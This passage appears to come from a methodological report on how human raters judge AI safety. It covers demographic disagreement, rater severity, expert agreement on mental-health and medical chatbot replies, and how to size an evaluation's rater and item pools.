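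Eleven of the 19 returning raters changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Each rater could have repeated at most 990 conversations with 25 questions each, so this person changed at least 13% of their repeated answers. The paper doesn't compare the majority labels from the two rounds, which would have been the best test of whether a new pool of raters reaches the same verdicts.

American raters' answers resembled one another more than Indian raters' did. Women's answers were very similar to one another and differed significantly from men's, which varied more. Differences between raters from the two recruitment platforms were not statistically significant.

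### One conversation, two groups

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation, out of 350, in which the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans made Black raters more sensitive to the exchange. That is very plausible, but they picked this conversation as an illustration. With groups this small and 350 conversations to choose from, chance alone would produce several gaps as wide.

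Across all 1,340 conversations in both samples, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two had stronger effects. By their estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to do so. An average for "women" or for "Asian raters" would have hidden both results. They also report a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear because the text describes fewer "safe" ratings from older people, while a figure caption describes fewer "unsafe" ones.

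### DIVE: generated images

To balance DIVE's 637 crowd workers, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings.

The researchers recruited "East Asian" raters from the platform's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories and "South Asian" raters from its South Asian and Southeast Asian categories, so these groups are broader than their names suggest. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a community-college education. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people in Korea or Lebanon would react to the same pictures.

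Overall reliability was only 0.24, but the researchers deliberately chose contested images, starting with those that three of six earlier judges (the submitter and five policy raters) had called unsafe. As a result, 53% of the pairs in DIVE had two to four "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 17% in the full collection.

The figure of 0.24 therefore doesn't estimate how well people would agree about ordinary outputs. Reliability for ordinary outputs could be higher, because fewer of them are borderline, or lower, because chance-corrected coefficients fall when unsafe labels are rare.

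The differences between groups were small but consistent in direction. The researchers measured them by calculating the probability that a rating from one group was higher than a rating from another on the same topic, after adjusting for the raters' other characteristics. A probability of 0.5 means no difference, and this kind of test normally counts a tie as half a win. The table also gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.

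| Comparison | Harm to oneself: probability | Average scores | Harm to others: probability | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.33 and 1.24 |
| Black higher than White raters | 0.57 | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.35 and 1.15 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.502 | 1.28 and 1.27 |

A woman's score would be higher than a man's in 55 out of 100 comparisons, and a Black rater's would be higher than a White rater's in 57. These differences show up over many comparisons but are nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. The difference between generations is too small to matter, even though the paper reports it as statistically significant. The researchers don't mention adjusting their tests to account for each person supplying about 50 ratings, so they probably overstate the statistical significance of their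 results.

The gaps narrowed when raters judged harm to other people, mostly because the groups with lower scores raised theirs more. White raters' average rose by 0.38 and Black raters' by 0.15. One likely reason is that raters answering this question are all estimating how the public would react, and they know something about what offends people unlike themselves. An evaluation that asks about harm to others should therefore depend less on who the raters are, but it will also capture less of what they personally feel.

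Small differences between groups' average ratings can still change the label of some images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary evaluations by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then applying a threshold to the average of each set. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the repetitions. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, the counts ranged from 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (5% to 6%), which is more than the averages alone would suggest.

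### The group association index

A group's average score doesn't show whether its members agree with one another. A group could have a high average because everyone in it is a little stricter than other people, or because three members flag everything. To measure how far a group shares a view of its own, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

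Researchers usually measure agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement between the group and outsiders with cross-replication reliability, then divide the first by the second to get an index. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. A higher value means that they agree more with one another than with outsiders. A value below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, often because the category combines people with different views.

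To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic details among the raters while keeping the ratings fixed, and count how often a random group gets a more extreme value. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings across many tests.

| Dataset and group | Within the group | With outsiders | Index | Significant after correction |
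|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| DICES, Latino raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | No |
| DICES, Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |
| DIVE, Black Gen Z | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 | Yes |
| DIVE, Black Millennials | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 | Yes |
| DIVE, East Asian Gen X | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 | No |

For DICES, the researchers tested 20 overlapping groups of raters. Six had a significant index before correction, but only White men's stayed significant after it. Chance would have produced about two of the six, because the test is one-sided and its direction depends on which side of the shuffled values the real one falls. The result for White men rests on only nine raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's agreement to a strong preference for "safe", which the men chose almost three times as often as "unsafe". That can't fully explain the agreement,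 because alpha corrects for uneven label frequencies.

The result for young Black raters in DIVE is better supported, because the groups are larger and two neighbouring age groups have similar values. Young Black raters agree with one another more than with other people, but agreement within the group is still low, at about 0.3.

The index can also be high because its denominator, agreement with raters outside the group, is tiny. The highest index in the paper comes from another dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social-media posts were. For raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, the index was 2.2, but agreement was only 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with everyone else. In the same dataset, raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa each had an index between 1.2 and 1.4 that remained significant after correction.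 Region therefore seems to affect how people judge offence, although raters within each region also agreed poorly.

### Rater severity

The group association index combines two kinds of difference. Outsiders might disagree with a group about which items are worst, or they might agree about that and simply flag fewer of them. A many-facet Rasch model tries to isolate the second kind, which is rater severity. The method comes from educational testing, where it adjusts for lenient and harsh examiners. In its basic form, each rater has one severity and each conversation has one level of apparent harm:

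log-odds of "unsafe" = rater's severity + conversation's level of harm

The odds are the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "not unsafe". If an average rater has a 30% chance of flagging a conversation, a rater whose severity is one unit higher has a 54% chance. Because the model estimates everything together, it can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to see unsafe conversations.

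In 2025, researchers applied a version of this model to DICES, adding terms for race, gender, topic and their combinations. Across the 36,400 ratings, Asian raters chose "unsafe" 39.1% of the time, White raters 28.7%, and Black, Latino and multiracial raters, whom the researchers had merged into one group, 33.9%. In the model, the coefficient for White raters was 1.05 units below that for Asian raters, with a standard error of 0.47. Gender and age made no significant difference.

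With a standard error of 0.47, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.0 units. The estimate applies only to conversations about gender and sexuality, the model's reference topic. For conversations about health, the estimated gap was only 0.37. Only one of the reported interactions between race and topic was significant at the usual 5% level, although the analysis presents such changes from topic to topic as an important finding. The model contains 18 interactions of race or gender with topic, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. The published fit statistics match a model fitted to 10,000 ratings, so the coefficients probably come from a sample of the data.

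The Asian raters were the strictest group on average, but they agreed little with one another (alpha 0.145, group association index 0.87). Homan and colleagues found that East Asian and South Asian women differed from White raters in opposite directions, so the label "Asian" may have combined people with different standards.

The analysts also simulated panels of three to ten raters from the DICES data. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for panels of three to 70.3% for panels of ten. More diverse panels were more reliable, but larger panels also tended to be more diverse, so the simulation can't show that diversity caused the improvement. Average agreement between pairs of raters doesn't rise just because a panel is larger, so the increase must depend partly on how the analysts chose the panels or combined their votes.

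### Responsiveness to severity

A rater's severity describes how high their scores are, but not whether those scores rise as the content gets worse. A rater who scores every image one point higher than other people is severe, but their scores are still useful for ranking images. A rater who gives every image a 2 has an unremarkable average, but their scores provide no information about which images are worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to give worse images higher scores "responsiveness to severity", where "severity" means how bad the image is rather than how strict the rater is.

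Nobody can observe directly how bad an image is, so the method needs a reference that labels each image safe or unsafe. It then combines two measures. The first checks whether each step up the scale means more danger. Among the images that a rater scored 3, a larger share should be unsafe than among those scored 2. For each score s, the method compares this share with the highest share found among lower scores:

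gain at s = sum, over every lower score i, of (share unsafe at s − highest share unsafe at any score from 0 to i)

It then adds the gains and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 for a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose the unsafe shares at scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The gains are 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.9, which total 3.6, so the result is 0.60. Swapping the shares at scores 1 and 2 lowers the result to 0.47, because items this rater scores 2 are now unsafe less often than items scored 1.

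The second measure is the probability that a rater scores a randomly chosen unsafe image strictly higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The two measures can differ, for example when a rater separates safe images from unsafe ones fairly well overall but uses the middle of the scale haphazardly.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to DIVE. When they used the policy raters' verdicts as the reference, Latino and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. When they instead compared the same ratings with those of the rest of the crowd, excluding the group being measured, Black groups did worst on both measures.

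A group may have a low value against the crowd because it rates carelessly or because it has a different idea of harm. The measure can't distinguish the two, but the group association index helps because careless raters wouldn't agree with one another. Young Black raters agreed with one another more than any other group in DIVE did, so their low values probably reflect a different shared standard. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that a crowd's judgement may miss how historically marginalised groups see harm, and they warn against using the measure to exclude groups.

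The measure is easier to defend for choosing individuals within a group. Mishra and colleagues propose selecting the most responsive raters from every group, so that every group stays represented. But if responsiveness is measured against the crowd's ratings, this favours the members of each group who think most like everyone else, which could remove some of the differences that the evaluators wanted to learn about.

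### How much a rater's group explains

Groups of raters can differ on average even when group membership explains little of the variation in ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI system, chosen to be mostly borderline, from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Education, gender, politics and experience of online abuse helped to predict the scores, while race helped only in combination with other variables.

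*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten datasets of subjective ratings. The raters' recorded characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%.

Most of the remaining variation comes from individual raters' personal standards, moods and errors, which makes it easy to mistake a few people's habits for a group's. Suppose the share of items a rater marks unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across raters, and two groups of 25 people are drawn from the same population. The difference between the groups' averages will have a standard error of nearly six points, even if the raters produce ten thousand ratings, because 50 people provide only 50 independent pieces of evidence about the groups.

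Apparent differences between groups can disappear when an analysis accounts for differences between individual raters. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate how offensive online comments were. Black raters gave significantly higher scores and Latino raters significantly lower ones. Scores also varied with age, but women and men didn't differ. Their model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters. In *Who and What?* (2026), Maurer, Linde and Lapesa reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each rater, and no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself any more. They found the same in a second dataset, on hate speech.

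Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have removed some real differences along with the false ones. A few combinations of rater group and text feature still showed an effect. For example, the presence of hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Hindu raters also seemed to react differently to texts with slang and misspellings, but this result arose because they happened to receive more of these texts and rated them as not hateful.

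Maurer and colleagues also tested whether such findings hold with different raters. They randomly divided the raters who gave the offensiveness ratings from 21 countries into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, even though each half had more than 2,000 raters. An evaluator who adjusted a panel to fit the effects found in one sample would therefore be adjusting partly to noise.

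Knowing a rater's group also helps little in predicting that person's ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict individual raters' labels for toxic text, and adding demographic information didn't significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average behaviour describes each of its members.

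However, differences between groups can matter even when they explain little of the variance in ratings. Suppose that two groups rate 970 of 1,000 replies alike, and that on the other 30, which are about racial violence, 70% of one group and 36% of the other say "unsafe". The groups' overall unsafe rates would differ by only one percentage point. Group membership would explain almost none of the variance, although the chatbot has a serious problem that one group notices far more often.

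### Does a panel need to be demographically balanced?

Many researchers conclude from such differences that a panel should include equal numbers from each group. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose choosing which characteristics to balance by comparing the highest group association index within each one and giving priority to those with the highest values. In DICES, this favours the combination of race and gender (1.26, for White men) over age (1.05).

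The rule has a statistical weakness. The data contain ten combinations of race and gender but only three age groups, and the combined groups are much smaller. The highest of ten noisy values will usually exceed the highest of three less noisy ones, even if no group differs from any other. The rule's results also don't carry over from one task to another, since it favoured region combined with age for the offensive posts.

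A balanced panel may also not represent the public. To measure how harmful the public finds a set of images, an evaluator should use a panel that matches the public or weight the ratings to match it. Black and White raters each make up about a fifth of DIVE's panel, and the average score for harm to oneself is 0.96. The same ratings would average 0.87 if they were weighted to a population that was 60% White and 10% each of the other four groups. Equal groups are useful for comparing the groups with one another.

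On a balanced panel, a minority's concerns can still be outvoted. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of the panel and 70% of its members call a reply unsafe, the same share as among Black raters for the lynching conversation. If 36% of the other raters agree, only 43% of the panel flags the reply, and it counts as safe under majority vote. To protect the smaller group, the evaluator would have to report its ratings separately or count a reply as unsafe whenever most of any one group objects. The second rule needs enough people in every group, since a majority of three or four raters can easily occur by chance.

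Whose ratings should count depends on the product and the question. For a chatbot that will launch in India, no mixture of American raters is a good substitute for Indian ones. For a test of whether a model follows a company's policy, raters' backgrounds matter only if they affect how people apply the rules, and it is more important that people of varied backgrounds help write the policy. For content that targets a particular group, Maurer and colleagues suggest choosing raters from that group. For example, many women of different backgrounds should rate a text that contains slurs against women, while uncontroversial items may not need a special panel.

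This targeted approach fits the evidence better than equal quotas for every item, because group differences are small on average, vary from sample to sample, and are sometimes large on particular content. Evaluators can find that content by having a varied pool rate a first batch, and then recruit more raters from the groups it concerns. They should also recruit enough people from each group that one harsh rater isn't mistaken for the group's opinion, which could easily happen with only nine White men.

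## Whether experts agree on what is safe

When lay raters disagree, evaluators often ask specialists for the correct label. Specialists may know facts that lay raters don't, apply a rule more skilfully, or have more authority to decide a question of values.

Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that life feels pointless and asks about doubling the dose. The chatbot warns against it, gives a crisis line number and continues the conversation. Whether a double dose is dangerous is a medical question. If the safety policy requires a suitable crisis resource, a clinician can probably judge better than a lay rater whether this one is suitable. But whether the chatbot should have continued the conversation depends partly on how to weigh the user's wish for company against the risk that the user will turn to a chatbot instead of a person. Psychiatrists have relevant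 experience, but so do patients and their families, and medical training doesn't determine which weighting is correct.

### Facts and their application

Experts agree most when a question has a factual answer. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific tasks, assigned each item one of five hazard levels by looking up the substance or pathogen in official lists, such as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and classifying the task's purpose by explicit criteria. A committee of AI models reached a weighted kappa of 0.96 with human experts, and their ratings never differed by more than one level. The paper contrasts this labelling with judging how harmful a reply is, which it describes as subjective.

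Specialists can also agree closely when they rate models' replies. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts on chemical and biological risks scored how well models resisted manipulation and how usable the models' harmful content was, with intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) of 0.91 and 0.85. Replies in such a test can range from firm refusals to full compliance, and a wide range makes a high ICC easier to reach.

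Experts agree less when they judge how someone has used a fact. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians graded AI answers to clinical cases. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 to 0.81 on whether an answer matched the right evidence to the case, but 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it applied that evidence properly.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

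In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Kiana Jafari and colleagues tested how much experts agree when they evaluate AI replies about mental health. They wrote prompts from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. In one indirect prompt, a user hints at a drinking problem by mentioning bad mornings and looks from their wife. The researchers collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

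Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them. They spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings before working alone. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, guided by written descriptions of each score. A higher score always means a better reply, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

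| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
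| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater ICC is below 0.40, so reliability is poor by the guideline the researchers use. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' average scores is 1.69 points, for boundaries.

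The experts disagreed widely about the most dangerous subjects. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so two 4s and a 5 give 0.44. It was 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although in its figures replies about hallucinations were slightly more disputed, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Each category had only 36 replies, so the true gap between suicide and ADHD could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

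The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. B cared most about whether users would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply failed if it drove them away. C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know those circumstances, C gave a high boundaries score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 92% of replies a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

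Jafari and colleagues describe C as the strictest of the three, finding the replies less helpful and more harmful than A and B did. The claim about harm appears to be mistaken, because they read C's high scores on the two harm factors as more harm, while their rubric defines a 5 as no harm. If C followed the rubric, C considered the replies safer than A and B did, but gave them the lowest ratings for boundaries and empathy.

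### What a negative alpha means

Alpha is negative when two ratings of the same reply differ more, on average, than two ratings picked at random from all the data. Suppose raters A and B give every reply a 4 for boundaries and rater C gives every reply a 2. Two ratings of the same reply always come from different raters, and their average squared difference is (0 + 4 + 4) / 3, or 2.67. Two ratings picked at random come from the same rater, and therefore match, about a third of the time, which lowers the average squared difference to 1.78. Alpha is 1 − 2.67 / 1.78, or −0.5.

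In this example, nobody ranks the replies in the opposite order to anyone else. Jafari and colleagues interpret their alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. That is true of the psychiatrists' overall scoring levels, but the slightly positive ICC for boundaries suggests that their scores for individual replies rose and fell together a little. If their alpha used squared differences, a rough calculation from the published averages and coefficients suggests that about 70% of the variance in the boundaries scores came from differences in rater severity. Excluding severity would raise the ICC to about 0.3, which is still low but does not suggest that the psychiatrists scored in opposition to one another.

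A coefficient can also fall below zero because the items hardly differ, as in the delusion study. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts graded the overall quality of AI-written analyses of lung-cancer data and had an ICC of −0.15. Their scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system. A lack of clear differences between replies probably also lowered the psychiatrists' coefficients for harm. Their average scores on the two harm factors were all between 3.94 and 4.78, so they considered most of the replies fairly safe.

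### The clinicians who rated ChatGPT

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

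These percentages can't be compared with ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295, although they look far better. Raw agreement isn't corrected for chance, and correcting it requires the share of replies marked undesired, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Agreement of 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if clinicians marked half of the replies undesired, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they marked a fifth. An ICC depends on how much the replies vary, and it treats a 3 and a 4 as a disagreement even if both psychiatrists would have called the reply acceptable.

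Raters agree more often by chance when one label is much more common than the other, and kappa corrects for this. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians judged whether AI answers to Japanese patients met specific criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, physicians agreed slightly more often, in 77.5% of cases. But they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, which makes chance agreement more likely, so kappa works out at only about 0.37.

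A comparison would require OpenAI to publish, for each subject, how many pairs of ratings agreed that a reply was desirable, agreed that it was undesired, or disagreed. Readers would also need to know the clinicians' instructions and how many clinicians rated each reply. Jafari and colleagues have released their individual ratings, so anyone could convert their five-point scores to two labels and calculate the same kappa. Even then, the two groups would have judged different replies, and OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The fairest test would have both groups rate the same replies on both scales.

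### Physicians grading health answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each physician decided whether an answer met one criterion, such as seeking missing information or referring an emergency. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but little of this was due to some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, from physicians reacting differently to it, or from chance.

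The large differences in severity among the three psychiatrists aren't typical of all medical raters. The HealthBench physicians answered narrower questions, with only "met" or "not met" as options, which leaves less room for a personal standard. Their outlooks could still have differed in ways that affected only some cases, which the analysis can't distinguish from chance.

Missing information predicted disagreement better than medical uncertainty did. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message left out context or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. One likely reason is that physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and expect the chatbot to admit it, but they fill gaps in a patient's story differently. Psychiatrist B described the same problem when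 rating replies to strangers: "I might imagine a different person than you do." But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the context were added.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of Chinese-language physician ratings and found that many of the sharpest disagreements concerned plausible answers that left out information, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take a drug.

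Experts may also contradict their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For borderline abnormal cells, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. None of the HealthBench physicians or the three psychiatrists rated the same item twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from such inconsistency.

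Very high agreement may depend on how researchers define it. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible medical actions from 1 to 9, and report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions. They count ratings as concordant if they are no more than two points apart. But on this scale, omitting an action rated 7 does mild harm and omitting one rated 9 does severe harm, so concordant physicians can still disagree about how dangerous an omission is. The researchers also kept a case only if every specialist reviewer approved both the case and the recommended treatment, which probably removed some contested cases. They acknowledge that ratings of severe harm are noisy, and count harm as severe only if all three physicians did.

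### Training, discussion and adjudication

The three psychiatrists disagreed about suicide risk, but other clinicians have agreed on it much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. They used a rubric called VERA-MH, which has questions about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Its developers say in *VERA-MH* (2026) that narrower questions and a fixed path through them helped AI judges agree with clinicians at least as closely.

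The rubric also settles the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that does not remind users that it is an AI receives a middle rating, meaning its behaviour is not ideal but unlikely to do harm. Clinicians can apply this rule even if they consider it too strict or too lenient.

The clinicians trained together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 and 0.77 for all 90, so there is no sign that the feedback raised agreement, though it may have kept agreement from falling. No untrained group rated the same conversations, so the effects of training and the rubric cannot be separated. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful tweets, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those with a short definition, so the rubric probably contributed a good deal to the clinicians' agreement.

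Other features of the study also favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and may have shared its habits and risk guidelines. The simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate danger, and the ratings were well spread over four categories. But in 27.5% of the clinicians' disagreements, one chose the best category and another the worst, partly because a single failure puts a chatbot in the worst category.

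Adjudication settles disagreements after the raters have finished. It produces a single label without necessarily changing anyone's mind. The two physicians in the Japanese study disagreed on about 220 of their 911 shared judgements. Hisada and colleagues then resolved every disagreement in a review led by physicians on the research team. Anyone who uses the resulting gold labels without the original ratings can't tell which ones the physicians disagreed on.

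Whether discussion makes labels more accurate depends on what people discuss. Localising one HealthBench case about cough syrup required knowing that the Japanese product has different ingredients from the Italian one. A physician who knows this can correct a colleague, and both can check the package insert. Raters cannot consult a document to settle whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it is an AI. Discussing that question may produce a better argument, but it may also end with everyone deferring to the most senior person.

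Evaluators could test whether discussion improves accuracy or only produces conformity by training two panels separately and including some items with independently established answers. If discussion improves accuracy, both panels should get more of those items right. If it produces only conformity, members of each panel will agree more with one another, but the two panels will agree with each other no more than before. None of these clinical studies ran such a test, so they provide evidence that rubrics and training increase agreement, but not that they improve accuracy.

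### Whether the disagreement is irreducible

Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration or adjudication couldn't resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. They think the psychiatrists understood the rubric but had different professional outlooks, and that agreement would require someone to give up their outlook. They also argue that discussion can't uncover a correct answer where none exists, and that long calibration might only teach experts to conform.

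The worry about conformity is reasonable, but the boundaries scale is weaker evidence of irreducible disagreement than it seems. A 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep partly fits both descriptions. C based the rating on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Separate questions about the disclaimer, the overstepping and the recommendation would probably have removed much of the disagreement, though experts could still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

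Raters can apply a common rule without giving up their professional outlook. Policy raters apply rules they dislike, and the VERA-MH clinicians agreed with each other fairly well under a rubric that some of them may have wanted to change.

The study had only three psychiatrists, each with a different outlook, so it can't separate the effect of C's cultural approach from C's personal scoring habits. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they gave their ratings, and people don't always explain their past decisions accurately. All three trained in the United States, used a new rubric and saw single replies rather than full conversations. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their result an existence proof, and it does show that qualified experts can agree poorly after careful preparation. To show that the disagreement is irreducible, they would have had to try to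 reduce it, for example with clearer scales, fuller conversations and a second round of ratings.

Psychiatrists who agreed on every fact and every word of a rubric would probably still disagree on some cases, such as how much risk a chatbot should take to keep a lonely user talking. An evaluator can settle that question for one test by writing a rule, but should say who chose it, because the choice is a policy decision and patients may reasonably want a say. Even unanimous experts could be wrong about which replies lead to harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide among psychiatric patients only marginally better than chance.

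## How many items and raters an evaluation needs

An evaluator who can pay for 5,000 ratings could have five people rate each of 1,000 chatbot replies, or 50 people rate each of 100 replies. For about the same cost, one plan can give a much more precise estimate of the share of replies that are unsafe.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose the same K raters rate all N items, and each rating counts as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Statisticians split a rating into four parts:

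rating = overall average + item's difference + rater's severity + remainder

The remainder includes the rater's particular reaction to that item and any slip of attention. The evaluation's score is the average of all N × K ratings. When independent quantities are averaged, the variance of the average is their variance divided by how many there are. The items supply N independent differences. Each rater has only one severity, which is present in all N of that rater's ratings, so there are K independent severities however long the raters work. The remainder is new in every rating. Adding the three parts gives:

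variance of the score = item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

The standard error, the typical size of the score's chance error, is the square root of this variance.

An evaluation in which 40% of ratings are "unsafe" and raters' personal unsafe rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points could have an item variance of 0.10, a rater variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.12. With 1,000 items and five raters, the variance of the measured unsafe rate is 0.0001 + 0.004 + 0.000024, giving a standard error of about 0.064. With 100 items and 50 raters, it is 0.001 + 0.0004 + 0.000024, giving a standard error of about 0.038. The first plan would measure the 40% rate to within about 13 percentage points either way, and the second to within about 7.

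In the first plan, 97% of the variance comes from having only five raters. Having them rate 10,000 items instead of 1,000 would cost ten times as much and reduce the standard error only from 0.064 to 0.063. The second plan has only 100 items, so adding raters could not bring the standard error below 0.032.

Many evaluators would miss the problem because they calculate the standard error only from the spread of the item averages. For the 1,000 items this gives 0.011, about a sixth of the true standard error. A 95% confidence interval based on it would contain the true rate only about 27% of the time, compared with about 66% for 100 items and the same five raters. Collecting more items therefore makes the interval less likely to contain the true rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same effect with AI models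 as judges. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

The smaller figure is right if a company always uses the same five policy raters and only wants to know how those five would rate more outputs, because their severity is then a fixed feature of the test. That severity becomes a source of error if the company presents the result as what trained raters in general would find.

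Evaluators can also estimate the standard error by resampling. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method for a table with one row per item and one column per rater. The evaluator draws rows at random with replacement, draws columns the same way, recalculates the average from the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty from both items and raters. Resampling only the items would leave out the uncertainty from raters.

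### Ratings per item and people in the pool

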